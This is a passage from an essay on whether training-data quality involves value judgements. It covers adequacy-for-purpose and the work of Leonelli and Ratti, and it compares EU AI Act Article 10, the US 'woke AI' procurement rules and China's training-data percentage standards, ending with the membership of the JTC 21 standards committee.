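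A more serious problem is that users can't reweight data that a developer has discarded. If a filter keeps a random tenth of some kind of page, a later user can compensate by counting each remaining page ten times. Under GPT-3's rule, each remaining page with a score of 0.1 would have to stand for more than 300 pages. This is possible in principle, but the few remaining pages may not represent the rest well. If a filter removes every page below a fixed cut-off, later users can't recover those pages by reweighting.

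Common Crawl is public, so someone with enough money and computing power could start again from the original pages. No one can do this with private data that the owner has deleted. People who use a finished chatbot are in a worse position than either company because they usually receive neither the pages nor the scores.

Douglas similarly argues against leaving values to the users of science, because public officials never hear about many of the early choices and so can't take the risks into account. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion on pragmatic grounds for scientists who advise policymakers. Jeffrey's proposal therefore works best when the maker of a dataset keeps the doubtful items and the user can choose among them.

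### Whether quality for a purpose is a plain fact

Someone can also defend the objectivity of data quality by arguing that values determine only what we want data for, and that whether the data are good enough for that purpose is a fact. The philosopher Wendy Parker's idea of adequacy for purpose, which she first developed for scientific models, is a careful way to state the second claim. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, apply it to data.

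In their basic definition, a dataset is adequate for a purpose on a particular occasion if using it would achieve that purpose, or would be very likely to. Suppose a meteorologist wants to know a town's annual rainfall to within 10%. Wind blows some rain past the gauge, but the total from the weekly readings is only 8% off, so the readings are adequate. They would not be adequate if she needed the answer to within 5%. They might still be adequate in a second sense if she has wind data and a reliable equation she could use to correct them.

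Data can be adequate for a purpose without being accurate. A scientist who wants to know whether an asteroid killed the dinosaurs can use a dating method that is wrong by several million years to check whether the impact and the extinction coincided, as long as the method is wrong by the same amount for both. Bathroom scales that read two kilos heavy are good enough for someone who only wants to know whether they have lost weight.

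Bokulich and Parker emphasise that a dataset's adequacy depends on the purpose, the user, the method and the circumstances together. Once someone has specified all of these, whether the dataset is adequate doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. If a meteorologist needs an error below 10%, for example, an error of 8% meets that requirement. This seems right, and it explains how two people with opposed values can agree about whether a dataset will do a particular job.

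But this defence moves part of the value judgement into the description of the purpose, since someone had to decide that an error of 10% would be tolerable. People also have to judge adequacy from incomplete evidence, so Rudner's argument applies to accepting the hypothesis that a dataset is adequate. A hospital should demand stronger evidence that a dataset is adequate for a cancer detector than a shop should demand for a system that recommends clothes, even if adequacy is a matter of fact in both cases.

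General-purpose models cause another difficulty, because their developers don't know in advance everything the models will be used for. Suppose a model trained on dataset A would score 80 at maths and 40 at moderating comments, while one trained on dataset B would score 60 and 65. Dataset A is better overall if maths gets more than about 56% of the weight. Otherwise, dataset B is better. The four scores are facts, but they don't determine what the weights should be.

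Bokulich and Parker expect accurate, detailed data to be adequate for a broad range of purposes, so a developer with an open purpose can still aim for accuracy and detail. But in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) argues that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good way to evaluate data when one group generates the data and another uses them. Wallis's example comes from software for studying communities of microbes. The separation is at least as great for web text, where the writer, the developer and the chatbot's user usually never meet.

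### Objects that become data

Leonelli (2015), in *What Counts as Scientific Data?*, argues that whether something is data at all depends on how people use it. On her relational account, an object counts as data if someone treats it as potential evidence for a claim and people can pass it around. Photographs, blood samples and a colony of mice can all qualify. She rejects the idea that data must represent a particular feature of the world, because researchers often collect data before they know what it will be evidence of, and because the same data can support claims about many different things.

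Web text fits this account well. Someone who posts a recipe for friends doesn't usually mean to produce data, but the recipe becomes data when a developer collects it to train a model. The makers of C4 used a blocklist to discard pages as waste, but those pages were the main evidence for the researchers who studied the blocklist. Whether the pages were good data therefore depends on who was using them.

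This doesn't mean that anything can be evidence for anything. Bokulich and Parker, who, unlike Leonelli, regard data as representations of the world, point out that rain-gauge readings can't be evidence about the mass of a distant asteroid. Leonelli also leaves it to scientists to assess whether a particular use of data is good. Her account gives us strong reason to doubt that quality is a fixed property of a dataset, but it doesn't show that judging quality always involves moral values.

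Leonelli's later work is more relevant to values because it describes how biologists judge data in practice. *Global Data Quality Assessment and the Situated Nature of "Best" Research Practices* (Leonelli, 2017) discusses five recognised methods: peer review of articles, ratings by database curators, the data producers' own judgement, automated checks, and user feedback. All have weaknesses. For instance, peer reviewers mostly assess an article's methods and claims rather than whether its data would suit another use.

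Leonelli thinks researchers therefore often fall back on an unofficial sixth method, which is to trust data from well-known and often expensive equipment. She and a colleague visited laboratories and interviewed researchers in Europe, the United States and Africa. Many researchers without the latest technology feared that richer colleagues would distrust their data. This fear can make researchers unwilling to share data or describe how they produced them.

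A laboratory's equipment is a reasonable clue to the accuracy of its data, but judging data by equipment also favours the questions that well-funded laboratories like to ask. Leonelli wants assessments to consider each laboratory's goals and means. This would be fairer and probably more accurate, though a buyer who has to compare hundreds of datasets could not do it for all of them.

### Complete records or representative ones

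Even people who agree on a purpose may have to choose between two kinds of quality. Ratti (2026) discusses this in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, as part of a broader argument about whether scientists are losing control of their methods. Scientists have "epistemic control" over a system to the extent that it meets the standards of their field and they can follow how it works. The philosopher Paul Humphreys worried that machine learning pushes people out of the centre of science, because nobody can fully understand what the models learn. Ratti replies that people still make many of the choices that shape a system, including those about data.

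Some of these choices make a vague ideal specific, such as whether to define representativeness by social, ethnic or technical factors. Other choices arise when ideals conflict. Ratti's example is medical data from an underserved area, which may be full of gaps. Including them makes a dataset more representative but lowers what Ratti calls its data quality. (Ratti uses the term more narrowly than ISO/IEC, which counts representativeness as one characteristic of quality.)

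Suppose a hospital has complete records for 900 patients, and a clinic in a poorer district has records for 100, of which 40 lack a blood pressure reading. Together, the records are 96% complete for blood pressure. A rule requiring 98% completeness would exclude the clinic, and with it every patient from that district.

The model's purpose settles part of this. If doctors in the poorer district are going to use the model, leaving out all of its patients is probably a bad idea. Staff could measure the 40 patients' blood pressure again, which would make the records both complete and representative, but it would cost money. If there is no money for this and doctors in both districts will use the model, the developer may have to decide how much accuracy for one group of patients is worth giving up to improve accuracy for the other.

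Ratti adds that methods can influence people's purposes. In cancer research, large machine-learning models are good at sorting tumours into types but poor at explaining how a cancer works, which is what molecular biologists have traditionally wanted to know. Biologists who adopt these models may therefore come to care more about prediction and less about explanation. This is a problem for the view that people first choose a purpose and then look for data to suit it. Developers of language models could similarly come to aim for whatever the standard tests measure.

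### Whether disagreement means there is no right answer

Even if judging data takes values, and people disagree about values, it does not follow that no dataset is really better than any other. That inference treats several different ideas as one.

Relativity to purpose is the least controversial of them. The historian and the manager want different things from the hiring table, but both can accept that it is good for the historian and bad for the manager, so they don't disagree about its quality.

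Reasonable pluralism is the view that several things are worth caring about, and that sensible, well-informed people can weigh them differently. The children's company and the medical company might each defend its cut-off on these grounds. But pluralism still rules out some answers. Douglas thinks it implausible to care only about public health or only about the costs to industry. A developer who gave no weight to wrongful removal would set the cut-off at 0 and delete every page with any chance of being harmful. One who gave no weight to wrongful retention would set it at 1 and delete nothing. A pluralist can reject both cut-offs and still doubt that exactly one number in between is correct.

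Relativism is the much stronger claim that a value judgement can be right or wrong only by the standards of some person or society, and that no standards are correct for everyone. A relativist would have to say that the American insurers who gave Black customers smaller benefits in the 1880s may have been right by their own standards, that the campaigners against them were right by theirs, and that neither side was right in any further sense.

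Disagreement alone is weak evidence for relativism. The seven pathologists disagreed about the rats' livers, but few people would conclude that there was no fact about which growths were cancerous. People may also disagree about a dataset because they have different purposes, expect different consequences, or stand to gain from a particular answer. Even the choice between the two worldviews about fairness depends partly on facts.

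A relativist could fairly reply that a longer experiment might settle the pathologists' dispute, but no experiment could settle how bad it is to lose a harmless page. If people still disagreed after agreeing on all the facts and purposes, that would be some evidence for relativism. But pluralism would lead us to expect the same disagreement, so we need other arguments to choose between the two views.

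Rudner was not a relativist in this sense, since he hoped for a science of ethics that would help establish which value judgements scientists ought to make, though he called it "a task of stupendous magnitude". In the meantime, he wanted scientists to be precise about the judgements they were already making. Developers could do this without settling the philosophical question. If a company states that it counted keeping a harmful page as four times as bad as losing a harmless one, its critics can dispute that specific ratio.

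### Defects that nearly everyone rejects

Some flaws cause much less argument. Hardly anyone wants a page of garbled characters, a collection of texts labelled with the wrong language, or a photograph of a car labelled "truck". People can agree on this without sharing any moral views, because such data are useless for almost any purpose. The historian and the manager would both want the firm to correct a wrong hiring date.

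Whether even these count as defects depends partly on the purpose of the dataset. Someone building a program to repair garbled text needs examples of it. Mohri and colleagues also found that pages with their words in random order could help larger models. But such uses are rare enough that a general standard can safely treat corrupted text as bad unless someone gives a reason to keep it.

People who agree that garbled text is bad may still disagree about what to do with it. Suppose the only web collection in some language has 10,000 pages, and 6,000 of them are garbled. Deleting the collection would also destroy the 4,000 good pages. Paying speakers of the language to check every page would save them, but the developer could spend the same money on a language with far more users. A program could sort the pages cheaply, but it would make mistakes, so someone would have to decide how likely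 a page must be to be garbled before it is removed. Losing a good page matters more when there are only 4,000 of them, so that threshold should probably be higher than it would be for English.

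## What the law demands of training data in the EU, the US and China

Lawmakers have made some of these choices for developers. The EU has set quality criteria for the data used to develop risky AI systems. The US government has set conditions on the language models that its agencies buy, and China limits how much harmful content public chatbots may learn from. These governments disagree about what makes a dataset bad, so one may require a developer to change data that another would accept.

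### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 applies to high-risk AI systems. Most of these are either safety-related parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems for sensitive tasks listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The hiring manager's tool for ranking applicants would be high-risk. The text used to train a general chatbot normally falls outside Article 10, though developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as publishing a summary of their training content.

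Paragraph 3 sets the main criteria for the data that developers use to train, tune and test a system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the paragraph in its current form. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative". They must also be free of errors and complete, but only "to the best extent possible". All of these requirements are judged against the system's intended purpose.

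The Commission's first draft, from 2021, lacked these qualifications. It required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", which hardly any real dataset is. Under that wording, the 4,262 missing cells in the census extract could have ruled it out for any high-risk use. Under the final wording, a provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) can keep data with gaps if it has done what it reasonably could to fill them. But Article 10 sets no numerical limits, so a provider can't know in advance how many errors are too many.

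The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, technical documentation and advertising. This makes fitness for use a legal standard, though a provider could still state a narrower use in its documents to suit its data. Including advertising in the definition makes this harder, because a firm that advertises its tool to hospitals across Europe can't easily claim that it intended the tool only for Danish patients.

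The data must also have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Under paragraph 4, the data must reflect the place and setting of that use where the system's purpose requires it. A recruitment tool trained on American CVs might fail this test in Poland. Several datasets can meet the criteria together, so a hospital's 900 complete records and a poorer clinic's 100 patchy ones might pass in combination even if neither would alone.

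Paragraph 2 concerns how providers manage their data. They need suitable practices for:

- design choices
- collecting data and tracing their origin, including why someone first collected any personal data
- preparing data, for example by labelling and cleaning them
- formulating assumptions about what the data measure and represent
- assessing whether there are enough suitable data
- examining possible biases and dealing with them
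- identifying gaps that prevent compliance, and ways to fill them

The duty to formulate assumptions may be the most useful of these. A firm that trains a model on past hiring decisions assumes that it hired the best applicants, and stating that assumption makes it easier to challenge. The duty might also have helped the makers of the American health algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were.

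Technical standards leave "unwanted bias" largely undefined, but Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to look for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must also take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. A disparity between groups is therefore not a defect in itself. A health app for women can use data about women only, and a statistical bias in a film recommender's data would rarely matter.

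The hiring table is different because EU law prohibits sex discrimination in employment. The provider would have to examine the gap between the men's 20% hiring rate and the women's 10%. It would have to take particular care if the tool's choices became future training data, since each round of hiring could then reinforce the gap. But Article 10 does not require equal rates and has no equivalent of the 0.8 threshold that American regulators use.

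One advantage of taking the boundary from discrimination law is that courts have spent decades working out what it means. But courts can also move the boundary, as they did in the ruling on car insurance, so an unchanged dataset could come to breach Article 10.

### Sensitive data and Article 4a

A provider can't look for ethnic bias without some information about people's ethnicity, but EU data protection law generally prohibits the use of such data. The ban covers "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. (Sex and age are not on the list, so the hiring firm could compare men and women without an exemption.)

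Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception that allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of personal data to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader exception in a new Article 4a. It covers providers of high-risk systems, providers of other AI systems and models, and deployers (organisations that use a system in their work). A bank that buys a credit-scoring model can therefore check it for ethnic bias without relying on the seller.

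Using the data must be "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. Six further conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the organisation applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
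- No other party receives the data or can access them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is sooner.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

These conditions protect people whose data a company uses without their consent, but they make the company's findings harder to check. An outside auditor seems to count as another party, and so would not be allowed to access the data. After the company deletes the data, nobody can repeat the test to see whether the correction worked. A dataset of volunteers, such as FHIBE, can avoid some of these problems because explicit consent is a separate exception to the ban.

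The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, commented on the Commission's draft in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported a broader exception in principle, because undetected bias can harm more people than the checks do, and because no list of high-risk systems can be exhaustive. But they wanted to restore the word "strictly", because they thought it too loose to require only that the use of sensitive data be "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for others.

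They also wanted to limit the exception for other systems to cases where the bias could do "sufficiently serious" harm, and asked for examples. They objected that the word "may" left it unclear whether the draft also created a duty to look for bias.

Lawmakers accepted most of this. The final text uses "strictly necessary" throughout and states that the exception for other systems creates no obligation to look for bias. A recital (an explanatory note at the start of the law) gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits and licences. However, the law omits the words "sufficiently serious". Instead, organisations can rely on the exception when a bias is likely to have one of the effects listed in Article 10, such as a negative impact on fundamental rights. A bias could meet that test without being especially serious, so the authorities' main worry about abuse remains.

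### When the European rules start

Article 10 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive tasks, such as recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Lawmakers blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The EDPB and the EDPS had expressed concern about the postponement and urged lawmakers to keep it as short as possible.

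Article 4a is in a part of the Act that already applies, so organisations have been able to use it since the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Providers can start checking sensitive data for bias more than a year before they have to.

Some systems may never have to meet the criteria. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, Article 10 applies to it only once its design changes significantly. The same rule covers further copies of the same model. A company with a poor dataset therefore has a reason to launch its recruitment tool by November 2027 and then leave the design alone. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, even if the design doesn't change.

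### The US order on "woke AI"

The American rules apply far more to the models that federal agencies buy than to the datasets behind them. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14319*, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them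 or can readily see them.

In the order, Trump mentions training mainly to explain what went wrong. His first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures because its developers had trained it to put DEI ahead of accuracy. But the order doesn't require any dataset to be accurate, complete or representative.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget's guidance for agencies, is similar. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, help for users, a way to report bad answers, and "model, system, and/or data cards", which are short technical summaries. Because of the "and/or", a vendor can meet this minimum without a summary of its data. The office notes that vendors rarely produce all three kinds of card.

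An agency that needs more assurance can ask what the developer did during training to make answers factual, which outputs its filters block, and how it tested for bias. One such test compares the responses to paired prompts, such as a request for a speech in favour of a tax cut and another for a speech in favour of a tax rise. The guidance applies to contracts for language models and expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the budget office extends it. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

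Data get slightly more attention in a contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026). Contractors must promise that they used reasonable processes to promote factual answers, including "curated data sources". They must also describe the data's characteristics "where reasonably knowable" and give notice of changes to their training sources that are likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety. The clause doesn't define a good source or set a limit on bad ones.

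The Energy Department's version of neutrality is also stricter than the president's. Trump's rule concerns judgements that developers encode intentionally. C4's blocklist removed pages discussing same-sex marriage, but its makers probably didn't intend to take sides, so a model made one-sided by the missing pages might not break that rule. The department's clause requires that default answers "do not promote or disadvantage" any party, ideology or viewpoint, whatever the cause of the imbalance.

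The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, followed with its own clause on 1 October 2026, before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon published guidance on the two principles that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

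### Arguments for and against the order

Trump's political case was that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The executive order contains a better argument, that ideological goals can make a model less accurate. A picture of a female pope is a factual error if the user wanted a historical pope, whatever anyone thinks of diversity. The order is also restrained in some ways, since it leaves the private market alone and lets vendors meet part of the neutrality test by disclosing the instructions they give their models.

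Merve Hickok (2026) makes a different criticism, arguing that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides only weak scrutiny of existing contracts. This seems fair, since agencies must request documents but need not test a model themselves. The Energy Department does somewhat better, because its contractors must run government-approved tests.

Technology companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, also objected to the GSA's draft, which included the unbiased AI principles, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The GSA had already softened an earlier version. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a June draft that would give contractors written notice and a chance to fix problems before losing a contract. They also wouldn't have to reveal trade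 secrets. Many developers treat their mix of training data as a trade secret, so an agency might learn little about it. Some of the critics welcomed the final clause but still worried about how it would work in practice, as Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

More fundamentally, people disagree about what neutrality is. Trump included "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the DEI concepts he objected to. Whether unconscious bias affects hiring is partly an empirical question, and a truth-seeking model should report the evidence, whichever side it favours. A rule that treats the concept as dogma is therefore not neutral. The budget office may have seen this problem, because it left out the words "such as DEI" when it restated the principle. The GSA removed a similar phrase from its draft.

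The two principles can also conflict. If one party claims that a vaccine causes a disease and good studies show that it doesn't, a truthful answer puts that party's view at a disadvantage, which the Energy Department's clause seems to forbid. Most officials would presumably put truthfulness first, but neither the order nor the clause ranks the principles.

### China's measures and their percentages

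China regulates training data directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, and the measures took effect that August. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, but not to systems that a company or university develops without offering them to the public.

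Under Article 7 of the Measures, providers must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take effective steps to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The April 2023 draft would have required them to guarantee these qualities, so Chinese regulators, like European lawmakers, dropped the demand for perfect data. Under Article 8, providers must also give annotators clear rules and check samples of their labels.

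Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits them from producing content that, for example, incites people to overthrow the state or damages the country's image. Providers must also prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health, including when they select training data.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025, quantifies some of these duties. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but the Measures require providers whose services could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment, and the standard is the obvious guide to passing one.

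The first number applies to each source of data, such as a website. A developer must assess a source's content before collecting from it, and must not collect if more than 5% is illegal or harmful. The developer checks again after collection, and must not train on the source if the illegal or harmful share is above 5%.

The other numbers apply to the training data as a whole. People must check a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must pass. Software, such as keyword lists and classifiers, must check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of those items must pass. An item passes if it has none of 31 listed risks, which fall into five groups:

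| Group | Risks | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the country's image, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Invasion of privacy, damage to reputation |
| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable medical information |

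A random sample of 4,000 items is large enough to estimate the share of bad items, even in a dataset of billions. If 4% are bad, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. Deciding which items are bad is harder. A 96% pass rate allows at most 160 of the 4,000 to fail, so if two inspectors disagree about 80 articles that might harm the country's image, half of that limit depends on who checks them.

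The 5% limit on sources appears to use a different list. TC260-003, the 2024 technical document the standard builds on, takes its definition of illegal and harmful content from China's rules for online content. Those rules list 11 kinds of illegal information, including rumours that disturb social order and insults to national heroes. They also list nine kinds of "unhealthy" information, including exaggerated headlines, hype about scandals, and improper comments on disasters. Under TC260-003, developers also must not train on information that Chinese authorities have blocked, and must balance foreign sources with domestic ones.

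China's approach has an advantage over the EU's because a developer knows which figures it has to reach and another inspector can repeat the count. But the precise percentages are based on very broad categories. As with ETSI's coverage score, the figure is only as good as the list it is based on, and China's list includes true statements that the government doesn't want people to read.

### One news corpus under three sets of rules

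Suppose a company sells an archive of a million English-language news articles from a national newspaper, a tabloid and a foreign affairs magazine. One customer wants to train a tool that ranks applicants for management jobs in the EU, and will launch it after Article 10 starts to apply. Another is building a chatbot for an American federal agency, and a third is building one for the Chinese public. The archive contains 40,000 profiles of business executives, 90% of whom are men, which matches the real share of men among executives.

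| In the archive | EU recruitment tool | US agency's chatbot | Chinese public chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented stories | Errors to remove as far as possible | A problem if the chatbot repeats them | Inaccurate, and possibly illegal rumours |
| Profiles of executives, 90% of them men | A bias to examine and probably reduce | No objection | No set limit, but the provider must prevent sex discrimination |
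| Editorials that mostly favour one American party | A problem only if they affect applicants' rights | A problem if the chatbot's default answers lean the same way | Probably no objection |
| True reports of the 1989 killings in Beijing | Accurate, but irrelevant to the job | Useful for truthful answers | Harmful content |
| Celebrity scandals | Irrelevant to the job | No objection | "Unhealthy" content |

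All three sets of rules give developers a reason to remove invented stories, but the profiles are a harder case. The European customer could count each of the 4,000 profiles of women nine times, to match the 36,000 profiles of men. This might well be an appropriate measure under Article 10, although the reweighted archive would no longer reflect the real proportion of women among executives.

If the same developer offered its model to an American agency, the reweighting could be a disadvantage. Trump's order condemns "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and agencies may ask vendors about any changes they made to comply with foreign regulations. The reweighting wouldn't automatically make the model fail, because the test concerns the model's answers. But if someone asked for a typical group of executives and half of them were women, an official might call the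 answer inaccurate.

In China, the result depends on what counts as a source. Suppose Chinese inspectors would object to the following shares of each publication:

| Source | Articles | Illegal or unhealthy | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newspaper | 600,000 | 6,000 | 1% |
| Tabloid | 250,000 | 20,000 | 8% |
| Magazine | 150,000 | 18,000 | 12% |
| Whole archive | 1,000,000 | 44,000 | 4.4% |

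The tabloid and the magazine both exceed 5%, so the developer would have to leave them out, including 362,000 articles that nobody objected to. If the seller presented the archive as a single source, it would pass, at 4.4%. It would probably still fail the manual check, because if the same articles failed there, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 176 of them, for a pass rate of 95.6%.

The newspaper alone would pass comfortably, with about 40 failures in a sample of 4,000. A developer could save money by training one model on it for both the Chinese and the American customers. But if most of the archive's reporting on 1989 was in the magazine, the American agency's chatbot might lack information about the killings and answer questions about them badly. The agency would then have grounds to complain under the truth-seeking principle, even if every article in the training data was true.

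## Who makes the judgements, and who else could

Article 10 doesn't define how representative "sufficiently representative" is. Lawmakers left most of that work to a committee of CEN and CENELEC called Joint Technical Committee 21, or JTC 21. It is writing two standards on the subject: prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets, and prEN 18283, on managing bias. (The "pr" marks a draft.)

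### Two drafts

The same working group writes both. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, by the group's convenor, Davenport (2025), outlines them as they stood in June 2025. The dataset draft covers data from planning through collection, labelling and release to retirement. It will also define metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

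The group seems to have needed more help. Davenport marked the part on measures of bias "help welcomed" and asked for more input on how to govern datasets. The drafts left out the AI Act's exception for sensitive data, partly because the committee lacked the knowledge to deal with it. Davenport asked how anyone would standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

Both drafts are late. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC wanted the main AI Act standards to be available by the end of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes one of their remedies, a small group of already active experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. This may save time, but it also means fewer people write the text. In July 2026 the Luxembourg data sheet *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026) still listed both data drafts as under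 development.

The bias draft opened for public comment in October 2026, but the dataset draft doesn't seem to have reached that stage. The quality management standard, EN 18286, opened for comment on 30 October 2025, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and reached the Official Journal about a year later. At the same pace, the bias standard would reach the Official Journal around October 2027, two months before Article 10 starts to apply to recruitment tools.

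Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, reports that the bias draft requires a provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The provider must then choose a metric for each risk, justify the choice, and set its tolerance for errors before testing. It must record all of this in a bias profile in the system's technical documentation. Providers must test the data and the system's output, but the draft only recommends testing the effects on people in the real world.

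The choice of metric matters because the usual metrics conflict. In Napolitano's example, 100 people with blue shoes and 100 with red shoes apply for a job, and 50 of the first group and 20 of the second are qualified. Suppose a tool finds 80% of the qualified people in each group and wrongly recommends 10% of the unqualified people in each:

| | Blue shoes | Red shoes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified people recommended | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
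| Unqualified people recommended | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Total recommended | 45 | 24 |
| Share of those recommended who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The tool treats the groups equally on the first two rows and unequally on the last two. An employer who wants recommendations to be equally reliable would call it unfair to qualified red-shoe applicants, because recommendations of red-shoe applicants are less reliable. The draft acknowledges that providers can't satisfy every metric at once, and leaves them to choose. Companies will therefore make much of the decision that lawmakers had given to a committee.

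The draft's scope also gives companies considerable say. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's page on the project, describes the scope as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The law still limits what these companies may want, and the Charter's list makes them consider groups they might have ignored, but the people the system turns away don't write the specification.

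### Who attends, and who pays

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, tried to compile one from LinkedIn and other public sources for its report *Bias baked in* (2025). It found 143 people, of whom 54 represented corporations, 24 consultancies, 23 universities and think tanks, and 13 civil society. Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

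The list is incomplete because some members don't mention the committee online. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume that this skewed the result, but consultants have more to gain from advertising such work than civil servants do.

The European Commission later cited the committee's own survey, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may be closer than they look. Corporations alone make up 38% of the campaigners' list, and the survey may have counted some consultants as independents. According to the ETUC newsletter, 146 of the 195 eligible people responded to the survey. If everyone who didn't respond worked in industry, the other groups' share could be below 40%. Publishing each member's employer and, for consultants, their clients would largely resolve the disagreement.

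A head count is also a poor measure of influence. An officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the text. National delegations vote, and a multinational can join the national body in every country where it has an office. One expert recalled a meeting where people from seven countries made similar points and seemed to agree independently, but it emerged that "they all have the same line manager".

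Membership of a national body usually costs money, and experts generally pay for their own travel and hotels. These are small sums for a large technology company. One person from a non-profit needed nine months just to get access to the documents.

To reduce this gap, the EU funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. According to the European Commission, the annual grants average €1.37 million for the consumer organisation and €366,000 for the trade unions, but these cover every kind of standard, from toys to lifts. The four have no vote, but they do have some influence. The small business organisation runs the working group that drafted the quality management standard, and the consumer organisation has experts in all the working groups.

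### Whether a committee should decide

Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that the AI Act outsources difficult questions of value, such as how to assess and reduce bias, to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. They think the committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to answer these questions itself, but may never get an agreement if it waits for groups with opposed interests to reach one. It also risks writing a standard that is too vague to help anyone, or too detailed to suit the variety of systems and values it has to cover. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, raised the same worry about legitimacy while the Act was still a draft.

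Davis and Schmidt also explain why lawmakers rely on standards. A parliament would struggle to write tests for every kind of AI system and would have to rewrite them as the technology changed. A standard gives companies more certainty about what the law requires, and can draw on work done elsewhere. They admit that criticising this arrangement is easier than replacing it.

The European Commission adds that the committee needs industry because companies have the technical knowledge and will have to use the result. It rejected a proposal to copy the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, since these would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a fair argument about who should sit on the committee, but it doesn't explain why outsiders shouldn't know who the members are.

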